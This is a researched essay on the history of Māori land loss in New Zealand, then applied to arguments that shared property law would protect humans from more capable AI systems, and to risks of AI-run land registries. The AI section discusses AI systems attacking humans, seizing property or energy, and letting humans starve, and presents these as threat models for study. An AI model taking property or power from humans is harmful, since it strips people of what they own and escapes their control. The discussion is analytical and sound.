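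Māori were then between 15 and 20 per cent of the population, so a proportional share of the House's more than seventy seats would have been at least ten. The four Māori members could question ministers and present petitions, but they could not pass or block a law. Karaitiana Takamoana held one of the seats for most of the 1870s but could not use it to recover Heretaunga. In 1894 Hōne Heke Ngāpua, the member for Northern Maori, introduced the Kotahitanga movement's Native Rights Bill, which would have let Māori make their own laws. So many European members walked out that the House lost its quorum, and it rejected the Bill in 1896.

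James Carroll achieved more from inside the government. The son of a Māori mother and an Irish father, he won a general seat in 1893 and became Native Minister in 1899. But he depended on colleagues whose voters wanted land.

### Committees and the East Coast company

Many communities already had their own committees to settle land disputes. In 1883 Parliament authorised elected Native Committees, which could investigate claims and report on them, but the court did not have to accept their findings. Each committee's district was also very large and might include several tribes. An 1886 Act went further and let the owners of a block elect a committee to deal with it, but sales and leases had to go through a government commissioner. Māori made little use of the Act, and Parliament repealed it two years later.

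On the East Coast, the chief Wī Pere and the lawyer William Rees tried to use ordinary commercial law instead. In the early 1880s they promoted a company that took over land from its Māori owners in return for shares. The company planned to sell some of the land to settlers and use the money to develop the rest. It could sign a lease or mortgage as one owner, which avoided the need to collect hundreds of signatures.

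The scheme also put all the land at risk from a single debt. The company borrowed heavily, found too few buyers during the depression of the 1880s, and could not repay the Bank of New Zealand. In 1892 Carroll and Wī Pere became trustees of what remained. They sold some land to protect the rest, and a government-appointed commissioner later ran the estate. The scheme saved part of the land, but the owners did not regain control of it until the middle of the twentieth century.

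The owners of Mangatū No. 1, a block of about 100,000 acres inland from Gisborne, did better. A special Act of 1893 incorporated them under an elected committee. They were under the East Coast commissioner for three decades from 1917, and in 1961 they sold more than 8,000 acres to the Crown for planting to control erosion. But the incorporation still owns and farms most of the land more than 130 years later. Few other responses to the court kept so much land for so long.

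### The 1891 commission and the 1894 Act

Rees and Carroll led the official commission of 1891, which condemned both the court and the purchase of individual shares. They proposed a report on tribal boundaries before a hearing. They also wanted elected committees to manage land for whole groups of owners, mainly by leasing it publicly, which would have let a community earn money from its land without selling it.

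Parliament adopted only part of the plan. In 1894 it allowed owners throughout the country to incorporate, but it kept the court and banned most private purchases, so the Crown was again the main or only buyer. It also barred owners from incorporating where the Crown already had an interest, which was especially damaging because owners most needed to be organised in the blocks the government was buying.

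Taihape Māori had asked for something similar before the Act. In *Generic Closing Submissions on Issue C(7)*, written for the Māori claimants in the Waitangi Tribunal's Taihape inquiry, Hockly and Loader (2020) describe a plan that local chiefs put to the Crown in the early 1890s for secure titles, consolidation of their scattered interests, a committee of owners and access to state finance. They argue that the Crown ignored the chiefs. The Crown's own summary supports part of this account. In it, the Crown accepts that Ūtiku Pōtaka asked for a body of this kind in 1892 and that no owners in the district incorporated after 1894.

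The four requests were linked. Owners needed a secure title and a committee before they could borrow, and without a loan they could do little to develop land except by leasing it or selling some of it. A law that provided only the committee would have left them short of money.

### The land councils of 1900

The Maori Lands Administration Act 1900, which Carroll helped pass, was the most successful of these reforms at slowing sales. It set up regional councils with Māori majorities. Local committees could investigate title, and owners could hand land over to a council to lease for them. The Kotahitanga parliament stopped meeting soon after the Act passed, partly because its leaders hoped the new system would give them what they wanted.

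The government also stopped making new purchases, and by 1905–06 the Crown was acquiring almost no Māori land. This halt had by far the largest effect on the sales figures for 1891 to 1911.

But owners were slow to hand land over to the councils. After forty years of the Native Land Court, many did not want to give an official body control of what they had left. Hockly and Loader quote the Crown as saying that owners in the Taihape district placed minimal land with the councils or their successors, apart from land for native townships. Settlers complained that land lay idle, and the government lost patience. In 1905 Parliament replaced the councils with boards of three appointed members, only one of whom had to be Māori, and allowed Crown purchases to resume after a pause of about five years.

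The Crown argued in the Taihape inquiry that it was responsible for the laws that created the councils and boards but not for how they used their powers, because it did not control them. This may be a fair answer to a complaint about a particular lease, but it is less convincing for complaints about the system, since Parliament chose who sat on the boards and what they could do without the owners' consent.

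### The Stout–Ngata commission

In 1907 the government asked Chief Justice Robert Stout and Āpirana Ngata to find out how much land Māori needed and what should happen to the rest. They travelled through much of the North Island and made recommendations block by block. They thought the first priority was to settle Māori on their own land as farmers, with training and finance. They generally preferred leasing out any land Māori did not need, rather than selling it.

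Parliament acted on the part of the commission's advice that released land to settlers. Under the Native Land Settlement Act 1907, land that the commission considered surplus could pass to the boards without the owners' consent. The boards then had to divide it into roughly equal parts for sale and for lease, with the income going to the owners. Large-scale state lending for Māori farming did not begin until 1929, when Ngata was Native Minister.

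The Crown told the Taihape inquiry that the commission had benefited Māori by identifying the land they would need in future, but the commissioners never visited Taihape. A careful survey of needs was certainly better than buying land with no regard to what people had left. However, the commissioners identified several Taihape blocks for the boards or for sale because the owners had supposedly leased them or were negotiating to, and a lease did not show that the owners would not want the land back later. The boards never took these blocks over.

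The Native Land Act 1909 reopened most Māori land to private buyers, who needed a board's approval. Another decade of heavy sales followed, even though the commission had favoured Māori farming and leasing.

### How the court came to protect land

Māori opposition to the land laws revived after the *Maori Affairs Amendment Act 1967*. Part I of the Act applied to blocks with four or fewer owners (New Zealand Legislation, 1967), and officials moved many of these onto the general register. In 1975 Whina Cooper, a Northland leader then in her late seventies, led a march the length of the North Island to Parliament under the slogan "Not one more acre". The march made further loss of Māori land much harder for governments to defend, though it did not immediately produce a new land law.

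In 1993 Parliament passed Te Ture Whenua Māori Act, or the Māori Land Act. Its preamble describes land as a *taonga tuku iho*, a treasure handed down, and commits the law to keeping it with its owners, their whānau and their hapū, and to helping them use it.

The Act made it much harder to buy land share by share. The Māori Land Court's guide *Transferring Māori Land Shares* (2021) explains that owners can sell or give their shares only to "preferred classes of alienees". These include their descendants, relatives connected with the land under Māori custom, and other owners. In *Loach v Bidois* (2013), the court refused to approve a sale of undivided shares to an outsider, according to the Māori Law Review's summary, *Sale of undivided interests outside of the preferred class of alienees prohibited*.

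Owners can still sell a whole block to an outsider if people who own at least 75 per cent of it consent. The owners must first offer the block to the preferred classes, and the court must approve the transfer, according to *Alienation selling gifting and other land transactions*, a guide from Community Law, a network of free legal advice centres.

| | 1873 Act, as buyers used it | 1993 Act |
|---|---|---|
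| One owner's share | Buyers collected signatures from anyone willing to sell | Only relatives and other preferred buyers can acquire it |
| Whole block | Every owner had to agree, but the court could first cut out the sellers' part | Owners of 75 per cent must agree |
| First refusal | None | Preferred buyers |
| The court's role | Approved sales and partitioned land for buyers | Must approve the transfer |

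The new three-quarters threshold is lower than the unanimous consent required in 1873, but it protects land better because a buyer can no longer buy out owners one by one and then apply for their part of the block. Fragmented ownership also makes a sale less likely. If 640 people have equal shares, owners of 480 shares must consent. If a hundred of those owners have died without recorded successors, a seller needs the consent of 480 of the remaining 540, or 89 per cent. But a minority with less than a quarter of the shares can still be outvoted, and its members may not have the money to use their right of first refusal.

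The court's staff have changed as well as its rules. Boast describes the modern court as mainly protective, with largely Māori judges and staff. Some nineteenth-century judges also stood up to the government, but they worked under statutes that allowed individual sales. The modern court has a similar power over land transfers and can use it to prevent such sales.

### Has the Act reduced sales?

Judging roughly by the total area of Māori land, the heavy selling of 1891 to 1911 has clearly ended. The explanatory note to the *Te Ture Whenua Māori Bill*, a 2021 member's Bill published by New Zealand Legislation, put the total at 1.4 million hectares, and the Māori Land Court counted about 1.41 million in 2025. At the average rate of sale between 1891 and 1911, about 75,000 hectares a year, Māori would have lost 300,000 hectares between 2021 and 2025.

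It is much harder to tell how much of this is due to the 1993 Act. Between 1920 and 2025, the area of Māori land fell by an average of roughly 7,000 hectares a year. At that rate, four years' loss would be about 28,000 hectares, or 2 per cent of the total, which the rounding of the 2021 figure could hide. Land also enters and leaves the count when the court changes its legal status. By 1993 the Crown had stopped buying Māori land on a large scale, and much of what remained was steep or remote. The Act closed the main method of purchase, but fewer people were trying to use it.

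### What the protection costs

The rules that discourage buyers also discourage lenders. A bank lends against what it could recover by selling the land, and a share that only a limited group can buy is poor security. Owners can mortgage a whole block, but only if enough of them agree. The procedure is complicated enough that the Māori Land Court issued its *Practice Note for Lending on Whenua Māori* (2024) to guide owners, lawyers and banks (*whenua* means land). The note covers how owners approve a mortgage and how a lender can sell if the owners do not repay. The study of Native American land by Dippel and colleagues also suggests that such restrictions have an economic cost.

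Owners may need the court for ordinary decisions too. In a statement on a later reform Bill, the Parliamentary Counsel Office counted more than 200 provisions in the 1993 Act that leave a decision to someone's discretion. It cited a 2011 report on what Māori landowners wanted, which found that relying so heavily on judges made it uncertain whether owners could carry out their plans. It also noted that Parliament had written clear rules about selling land but had given much less direction about using it.

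After Cyclone Gabrielle in 2023, some families could not get recovery money because nobody had legal authority to apply on behalf of their land. The New Zealand Government press release *Protecting whenua Māori without holding whānau back* (2026) gives this as one reason for reform. The problem could affect many others, since more than half of all Māori land blocks have no management body.

The government also cites an estimate by its primary industries ministry that Māori land could earn another $2.3 billion a year if it reached its productive potential. Spread over all Māori freehold land, that is about $1,600 a hectare. The figure is revenue before farmers' costs. Changing the law would not produce all of it, because poor access, steep ground and lack of money also hold owners back.

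### The failed Bill of 2016

The most ambitious attempt to loosen the rules began with an independent review in 2012. The panel recommended a new law instead of amendments. According to the committee commentary in New Zealand Legislation's *Te Ture Whenua Māori Bill*, officials produced sixteen drafts over about thirty months, but some people still complained that they had too little time to consider the changes. Boast explains that one of the Bill's main goals was to reduce the court's powers significantly and leave more decisions to owners.

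Te Ururoa Flavell, the Māori Development Minister, told the Rotorua Daily Post that owners of 75 per cent would still have to support any sale, so the chances of losing land were "pretty much zip". The Labour MP Meka Whaitiri reported fears that the changes could lead to further alienation. Flavell was right that the main threshold would stay the same, but the court can also check whether owners have followed the rules, and a threshold protects people less without an independent check. Māori owners had seen this after 1967, when officials removed blocks from the court's protection.

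After the 2017 election changed the government, the new minister, Nanaia Mahuta, withdrew the Bill. In 2020 Parliament passed narrower amendments on inheritance and disputes. Mahuta said in Scoop's *Whenua law changes help whānau* that they would remove some of the barriers to succeeding to Māori land. The amendments were less controversial because they helped families get onto a title without making the land easier to sell.

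### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The government returned to the subject in April 2025. RNZ's *Government consulting with Māori landowners over changes to governing legislation* (2025) reported that Tama Potaka, the Māori Development Minister, said Māori land was often under-utilised and asked owners about changes to court processes, inheritance, governance and leases.

Potaka also proposed to limit the Māori Land Court's supervision of the bodies that manage land and money from Treaty settlements. In 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Nikora v Kruger* that the Māori Land Court could supervise Tūhoe's settlement trust. Ministers agreed to let such bodies opt out, and 42 of the 73 had asked to, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government moves to strip Māori Land Court oversight of settlement entities* (2026). Critics in Waatea News' *Concerns Raised Over Proposed Changes to Māori Land Court Powers*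 (2026) warned that this could weaken protections for hapū and whānau, who might have to go to the High Court instead.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Post-settlement Governance Entities (Exemption from Jurisdiction of Māori Land Court) Bill* (2026), published on 30 June, would still let an exempt trust use the court to resolve a dispute, but only by mutual agreement, so a trust could refuse. The settlement bodies have a reasonable claim to run their own affairs, and more than half of them want the change. But the request came from the bodies, and their members would lose an easier way to challenge them. The ten grantees of 1865 had shown how much being able to challenge the people who held land on behalf of others could matter.

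On 24 September 2026 the government announced that Cabinet had agreed to twelve amendments to the 1993 Act. The main one would give owners an optional management structure similar to the Wi Pere Trust, which dates from 1899 and is named after the East Coast chief. Owners who chose it could make more decisions without going back to court. Other changes would let land without a management body receive emergency funding, confirm that the court can decide who owns a house on Māori land, and let adopted people inherit from their birth parents. Potaka said the protections that keep land in Māori ownership would stay.

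Supporters of looser rules say in Waatea News' *Greater Flexibility for Whenua Māori Could Unlock Housing and Economic Growth* that the reforms balance protection with the need for housing and income. The September proposals fit that description better than the 2016 Bill, because the new structure is voluntary and leaves the restrictions on sale in place. The risk depends on details such as how much the managers could borrow without asking the owners. The East Coast company lost land through debt even though its owners had never agreed to sell it to the bank.

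Officials still had to draft the amendment Bill when New Zealanders voted on 7 November. Te Ao Māori News' *Final election result lands as special votes counted* (2026) reported that the final count gave the governing parties 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. The Prime Minister, Christopher Luxon, needed the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). The next government will decide whether to introduce the Bill.

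## Would sharing a legal system with AI systems protect human property?

Māori in New Zealand lost most of their remaining land while they shared a Parliament and courts with the people buying it. This history is a useful check on the argument, made by some writers, that humans could keep their property alongside far more capable AI systems as long as the same law governed both.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, makes the boldest version of the argument. His essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, proposes letting AI systems earn wages, make contracts and own property to reduce the risk of a violent AI revolt. He has future systems in mind. In a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that the rights should go to systems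 that pursue consistent goals over time.

### Why AI owners might leave human property alone

Assadi starts from the idea that secure property solves a coordination problem. People repair their houses and build up their businesses because they expect others not to take them, and everyone gains from that expectation. His main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Fellow feeling is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, leaving less for everyone to buy, including those who took the property.

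His historical evidence comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Expropriation probably made the collapse much worse, but it cannot explain all of it, because Russia was also fighting a civil war.

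Assadi thinks the same fear would restrain AI systems that owned property. An economy might have three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, from least to most capable, and humans who are less capable than all of them and no longer do useful work. If the B and C systems took all human property for that reason, the A systems would learn that owners lose everything once they become obsolete. They would expect to become obsolete one day too, so they would have a reason to oppose the theft. The C systems might never be in danger, but they would still employ or trade with the others, who might strike or demand higher pay if their property no longer seemed safe.

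This argument does not require AI systems to like humans or want anything from them. Humans could be rentiers, people who live entirely on the income from what they own. Assadi thinks the argument would hold even for an AI system that wanted only to make paperclips, since working, investing and buying paperclips would be less risky than rebelling.

Assadi's argument requires many AI systems that develop gradually. A single system that could overpower everyone and manage without them would have no reason to respect anyone's property. Assadi puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software, which might produce such a system, at 5 to 10 per cent. The argument also requires AI systems to have some trouble coordinating with one another, because if they could act as one, they would not need property rights among themselves. He expects them to coordinate better than humans but not perfectly,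 because even fully rational parties can hide information and find it hard to commit to future actions.

Assadi thinks humans could keep their property even if AI systems were more sophisticated than they are. A man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon does not take his stock. Assadi argues that when more sophisticated groups have gained by expropriating weaker ones, the two sides often met in war and did not share a legal system. Even then, the conquerors usually left the weaker group some property. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. He considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the colonisers' interests, and stresses that the two peoples shared no property system.

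Filan asked how likely human extinction or enslavement would be if people adopted the proposal. Assadi guessed 5 to 10 per cent, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Neither estimate includes futures in which humans stay alive and free but lose most of their property.

### Law without shared values, and trade in human work

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country for retirement. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want low prices, pleasant company and neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

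*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI system that wanted humans to have good lives would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. That is probably true, but Hanson's proposal is most useful if nobody can be sure of building such a system.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein recommend much the same rights as Assadi, but for a different reason. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) begins with a world in which AI systems have no rights. Humans and AI systems must each decide whether to attack the other, and the table gives illustrative payoffs.

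| | AI systems attack | AI systems do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and each get 1,000, when peace would have given each of them 3,000. A treaty would not help, because nobody could enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one to trade computing power for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals give each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would.

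This calculation treats a future deal as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. That might be realistic if the parties traded every few minutes. But an AI system that expected trade with humans to end soon would still do better by attacking.

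Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on human work staying valuable. They think it could, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and needs half an hour to do her tax return gives up $500 by doing it herself, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. AI systems short of computing power might likewise pay humans to look after their machines. But if they were short of energy, they would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and let humans starve.

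AI systems might also trade with humans only to get land or other resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that this would keep the peace "only until the resources were reallocated". Assadi's argument does not have this time limit because it does not require humans to offer anything, but it therefore depends almost entirely on AI systems fearing the precedent that taking human property would set.

The payoff table also represents humanity as a single player that gains from every deal. At Heretaunga, Tanner's group paid the ten grantees or their creditors, while members of sixteen hapū lost the land. A contract can benefit both signatories and still harm others who depend on the property.

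### Filan's objections

Filan doubted that taking human property would frighten AI systems that still did productive work. He argued that property rights are useful because they encourage people to produce things, but that humans in Assadi's future produce nothing. The AI systems could agree that workers would keep their property and everyone else would lose it.

Assadi replied that this would be a bad rule for anyone who expected to stop being useful. If upgrades could keep AI systems useful forever, he asked, why could they not do the same for humans? Filan answered that engineers could design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains did not evolve to be. Nobody can settle this disagreement yet, but Assadi's argument works only if AI systems expect to be in the humans' position one day and doubt that a rule against humans would stay limited to humans.

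Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs for food, even though they might worry that future AI systems will apply the same standard to humans. Assadi answered that pigs cannot understand an offer or respect anyone else's rights. He also said that most people have never thought about future AI systems, whereas AI systems will know that they have successors. But he admitted that the worry had not protected pigs. Filan added that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians.

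Another objection was that a single theft could set off others. Filan supposed that each AI system had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expropriate someone. If the systems decided independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 39 per cent with 100 systems and 92 per cent with 500. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He suggested that AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States would have found it hard to police Andrew Jackson because he was its president.

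Assadi also claims that property rights would encourage companies to align AI systems with human wishes, because a company could recover its costs only from a system that chose to hand over its wages. Filan thought that a company able to train such a system could train it to do whatever humans wanted, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi agreed, provided alignment were guaranteed to last, but he expects later systems' values to drift and sees property rights as protection for when they do.

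### The Jefferson concession

Assadi writes that Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and the government could acquire the rest. Andrew Jackson instead stripped the Cherokees and other tribes of land that treaties had promised them, and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers Jackson's policy racist and also irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers, which worsened the wars that followed.

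Assadi judges Jefferson's plan differently. He told Filan that the government would have made a "semi-coerced sale", offering ploughs or training for most of a tribe's land and recognising the tribe's borders around the rest. He thought the tribes might have needed only about a tenth of their land. When Filan asked whether such partial expropriation was always irrational, Assadi said it was not, and that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though he was "not saying it was just". He also said he was no expert on this history.

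This concession greatly limits how much protection the argument can support. A people that sells nine-tenths of its land under partial coercion has avoided total expropriation, but its property was hardly safe. In 1873 the New Zealand Parliament, reasoning much as Jefferson did, set out to make "surplus land" cheaper and easier to buy while leaving Māori enough to live on.

### The argument applied to New Zealand

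No published work appears to have tested these arguments against the history of the Native Land Court. Recent writing on Māori and AI mostly concerns data and culture. Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (2026) reports fears that technology companies are absorbing Māori culture without protection, credit or a share of the benefits, including by using recordings of traditional instruments without permission. Katharina Ruckstuhl, a scholar from Ngāi Tahu, examines Māori claims to control their own data in light of the legal doctrine that discovery gave Europeans rights over indigenous land.

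The history does not fit Assadi's pattern well. The Native Rights Act 1865 declared Māori to be subjects of the Queen, under the jurisdiction of her courts. The government recognised Māori as owners, and buyers paid for most of the land Māori lost afterwards. Assadi could fairly answer that, in the 1860s, Māori and settlers came from different property systems and had recently been at war. But in 1915, fifty years after the Act, the Crown began buying from individuals in Te Urewera without the General Committee's consent. If sharing a legal system protected weaker owners more as time passed, Māori land should have been much safer by then.

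Māori and settlers shared a legal system but not the same rules about land.

| | Settler with a Crown grant | Māori owners |
|---|---|---|
| Defending ownership in an ordinary court | Could do so | Could not while they held the land by custom |
| Possible buyers | Anyone | Often only the Crown |
| Keeping co-owned land together | A family settlement could require every trustee to agree to a sale | From 1873 a buyer could collect shares and have the court cut out that part |
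| Land for public works | Authorities took it less often | Authorities took it more often, in many cases without having to pay |

A settler could read the Native Lands Acts and see that they did not threaten his farm. The buyers of Heretaunga then borrowed more than the purchase price against it, so their lenders apparently did not expect them to lose the land as the previous owners had.

Suppose a settler owned land worth £1,000 and expected to gain £50 from a law that made Māori land easier to buy. His fear of losing his own land would outweigh that gain only if he thought the law raised the risk by more than five percentage points. If he put the extra risk at one in a thousand, his expected loss from the precedent would be only £1.

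*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post prompted by Hanson's argument, explains why the deterrent can fail in this way. Once a majority has robbed one minority, people expect the next robbery to be easier to organise, so many members of the majority have a reason to refuse. But the effect is weaker if an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, because people can treat the robbery as a special case. The post therefore warns against different laws for different groups. New Zealand had separate statutes, a separate court and a separate legal category for Māori land.

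Purchase also alarmed other owners less than open seizure would have, because a seizure gives everyone who holds a similar title a reason to worry. A sale gives the buyer a title that the courts will defend, and Parliament could change who was able to sell Māori land without casting doubt on anyone else's ownership.

The confiscations of the 1860s were outright expropriation, and they did not stop settlers from buying land. But they took place in wartime, so they are weaker evidence about how owners behave in peace.

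Assadi might point out that the government lost trust because of its methods, as he thinks Jackson did. This is partly true, since the King Country's leaders kept the court and settlers out for nearly twenty years. But the Crown was buying individual shares there by about 1890, so the distrust delayed its purchases without making them fail.

New Zealand's history therefore gives good reason to doubt that sharing a parliament and courts would be enough to protect human owners. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's version, because he asked for the same law on both sides. But identical rules can also hurt the weaker side. The 1967 Act, which made Māori land more like other New Zealanders' property, left some owners with less protection than before.

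### Where the comparison is weak

The best reason to think AI systems would behave differently from settlers is that an AI system might become obsolete. A settler knew he would never become Māori, so he could support a law against Māori owners without imagining that it would apply to him. An AI system might reasonably expect a better model to replace it within a few years, so older systems would have good reason to object if lawmakers took property from everyone who had stopped being productive.

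AI systems would have much less reason to object to a law that applied only to humans. Assadi doubts that AI systems would unite against humans. He expects coalitions that include both, especially if AI systems have rights and therefore share no grievance. New Zealand had mixed alliances too, but Henare Tomoana's military service for the government did not change the rules for his land. Alliances between particular humans and AI systems might similarly do little for human owners in general.

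We also don't know what AI systems would want. Settlers wanted farmland in particular places, and nobody could make more of it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson observes that richer people can outbid others for scarce things such as houses with sea views, but that this is less of a problem when the two groups want different things. AI systems might care little for farms or beaches, but they would probably need energy and sites for computers, some of which would belong to humans. Assadi told Filan that human bodies contain very little of the matter that humans control, so an AI system would gain far more by taking people's property than by killing them for their atoms.

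Humans could lose much of that property through sales that each seller was happy with. A reader of an online summary of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property in any case, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. He does not think this would be a disaster, and it need not be. If total wealth grew a hundredfold while the human share fell from 100 to 5 per cent, humans would be five times as rich as before.

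Māori still hold about 5 per cent of New Zealand, which supports Assadi's view that total expropriation is rare. But they did not receive the large gain in this example. Much of the money paid for Heretaunga went to creditors, and people who sold their land had no claim on its later rise in value. Humans who kept company shares or other assets that grew with the AI economy would do much better than those who sold everything early and spent the money.

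Money is also a poor measure of some losses. *Tiriti and Democracy, Part 6* (Salmond, 2022) quotes Renata Kawepo's complaint to the Superintendent of Hawke's Bay in 1863 that "our land is a rangatira [chief], but now it is being enslaved". Kawepo was objecting to people selling land for money at all. People might feel the same way about a home town or a burial ground, however much an AI buyer paid.

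The other large difference is that humans would start out writing the law. Māori had no seats in the Parliament that passed the Acts of 1862 and 1865, and only four in the House afterwards. At first, AI systems would be in that position, owning property under rules made by others. Commenters on *Beyond Control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI rights, discuss whether humans would pass a law to confiscate AI wealth. One reply relies on Salib and Goldstein's model, in which humans would lose more from ending trade than they would gain by confiscation.

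Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They note that foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure contracts and property without political rights, because crushing taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them. This reasoning holds up where a government mainly wants a group's trade or work, but it is weaker where the government wants the group's land, as Māori found.

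Humans could use their early control to write one set of property rules for everyone, or to require a community's consent before anyone sold certain assets. But if AI systems later held most of the wealth, they might gain influence over governments even without votes. Human owners would then need the power to block changes to the law. In Te Urewera, for example, Parliament kept its 1896 promise of committee control for only twenty years.

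## Could registries run by AI systems repeat the court's procedure?

Under the Native Land Court, people could lose land without anyone deciding to take it, because the judge's list of owners was final even for those who had missed the hearing. The same could happen if AI systems processed land claims under similar rules.

The risk to owners depends largely on whether software assists an official or makes the decision. If an AI model misreads an old deed and a clerk corrects it, the owner loses nothing, but the owner may have to sue to get the land back if the error goes straight into a register that courts treat as conclusive.

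### What registries use now

HM Land Registry, which records land ownership in England and Wales, already lets software complete some applications, such as those to remove a dead owner's name (*How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration*, 2025). In its latest business plan, the registry promised to automate residential mortgage applications in 2026/27 and leave complex cases to caseworkers (HM Land Registry, 2026). It wants to automate almost all simple changes by 2035, according to Legal Futures' *Land Registry “will automate all simple requests” by 2035*. The registry calls this automation and does not claim that an AI model makes the decisions, since a program can update a mortgage entry by following fixed rules.

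HM Land Registry uses AI to read old records. Its *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes a tool that uses text recognition and a large language model to extract local land charges, which are restrictions and debts attached to a property, from councils' files. The registry expected the work for the London borough of Newham to take 20 people three months, but four people finished it in four weeks, about a sixteenth of the expected labour. Staff cross-check the results, and the registry reports no quality failures so far, though handwritten documents and poor scans are still difficult. This is the registry's own account, and the tool extracts charges rather than ownership details.

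India's SVAMITVA scheme creates ownership records where none existed. After independence, government surveys covered farmland but largely left out the inhabited parts of villages, so families' claims to their homes rested mostly on possession, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. Since 2020, drones have photographed these areas, and the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, turns the photographs into maps. State officials then inquire into who owns each property and issue property cards, according to the Ministry of Panchayati Raj's *SVAMITVA Scheme* (2025).

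AI seems to have played little part in this so far. India TV's *Indian government aims to enhance rural land mapping with AI* (2024) reported a plan to use AI to find property boundaries in drone images. In its *AI/ML Hackathon*, which ran into 2026, the Ministry of Panchayati Raj was still asking teams for prototypes that could identify buildings, roads and ponds. The teams had images of ten villages for training and ten more for testing.

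Pātaka Whenua is the Māori Land Court's online record of its minutes and orders. Anyone can search it without logging in, and people can also file applications there, according to the Māori Land Court's *Our record*. People could use the previous system only in the court's district offices. The court's description of the portal does not mention AI. The court still makes the orders, and people can appeal against them to the Māori Appellate Court.

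Software makes some routine decisions in England and Wales, but none of these three bodies is known to let an AI model decide who owns land. The dangers below concern what registries might do later, although some of the weaknesses already exist.

### Claims that someone else starts

In the Native Land Court, one person's application forced everyone else with a claim to respond. Under SVAMITVA, the government starts the process for a whole village, including families who never asked for a card. Families don't have to apply, but they still have to check that the draft record is right.

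AI systems could also let private claimants start cases very cheaply. Suppose a company's software files 10,000 claims to other people's plots at £1 each, and each plot is worth £20,000. If one claim in a thousand succeeds because the holder never answers, the company spends £10,000 and gains land worth £200,000. In the 1860s the surveyor's bill discouraged at least some claims of this kind.

This would work only if the registry accepted unanswered claims without independent proof and charged very little for false ones. A £25 penalty on each of the 9,990 failed claims would cost the company about £250,000, more than it had gained. HM Land Registry currently offers some protection by keeping first registrations, which have no earlier title to check against, among the complex work for caseworkers.

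### Deadlines that people miss

*Drones To Resolve Rural Land Disputes* (Rupavath, 2021) reports that Amichand, a farmer in the Indian state of Haryana, was out when officials came to check a drone map. His son claimed to own the house, and the officials recorded the son as the owner. Amichand found out only weeks later. In the same village, Rawat Singh's brothers had sold a plot they owned with him, without his consent, and the survey recorded the buyer as the owner. Singh's family objected, but there was no public hearing, and eight months after a written complaint they had received no reply.

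The scheme's guidelines required a public meeting, but officials often went from door to door instead, partly because of the pandemic. These are a reporter's examples from an early stage of the scheme, so they cannot show how common such mistakes are now. But the mistakes, which officials made without any AI, closely resemble what happened to people who missed a sitting of the Native Land Court.

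Owners in Himachal Pradesh have 60 days to challenge a draft card, according to the Ministry of Panchayati Raj's *Implementation of the SVAMITVA in Himachal Pradesh* (2025). That may be enough for someone who lives in the village, but a son working in a distant city might not hear about the draft in time.

The mapping has also run well ahead of the checking. The table uses national figures from Nagaland Post's *SVAMITVA scheme* (2026).

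| Stage reached by November 2026 | Villages |
|---|---|
| Target | 333,000 |
| Drone survey finished | 328,000 |
| Map handed to the state | 317,000 |
| Map checked on the ground | 269,000 |
| Map opened to claims and objections | 246,000 |
| Property cards generated | 220,000 |

The minister responsible wants the states to finish by 31 March 2027. By June the scheme had prepared cards for 194,000 villages, according to ETV Bharat's *SVAMITVA Survey Nears Completion; 3.19 Crore Property Cards Prepared for Rural Households* (2026). It has added only about 26,000 villages in the five months since then. Reaching the other 113,000 in just over four months would require working about five times as fast. Officials in Madhya Pradesh are already under pressure to speed up. In September 2026 the state's chief secretary proposed cutting the time for registering a property from four or five months to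 one, according to Free Press Journal's *CM Mohan Yadav Steps In As Patwaris Flag Drone Survey Errors*.

AI could draft maps and ownership lists much faster than people can check them. That would do harm if the objection period ended before a landholder heard about the draft and officials then refused to hear a late objection. A registry could avoid this by starting the objection period only after it had reached the landholder.

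### Records that everyone must accept

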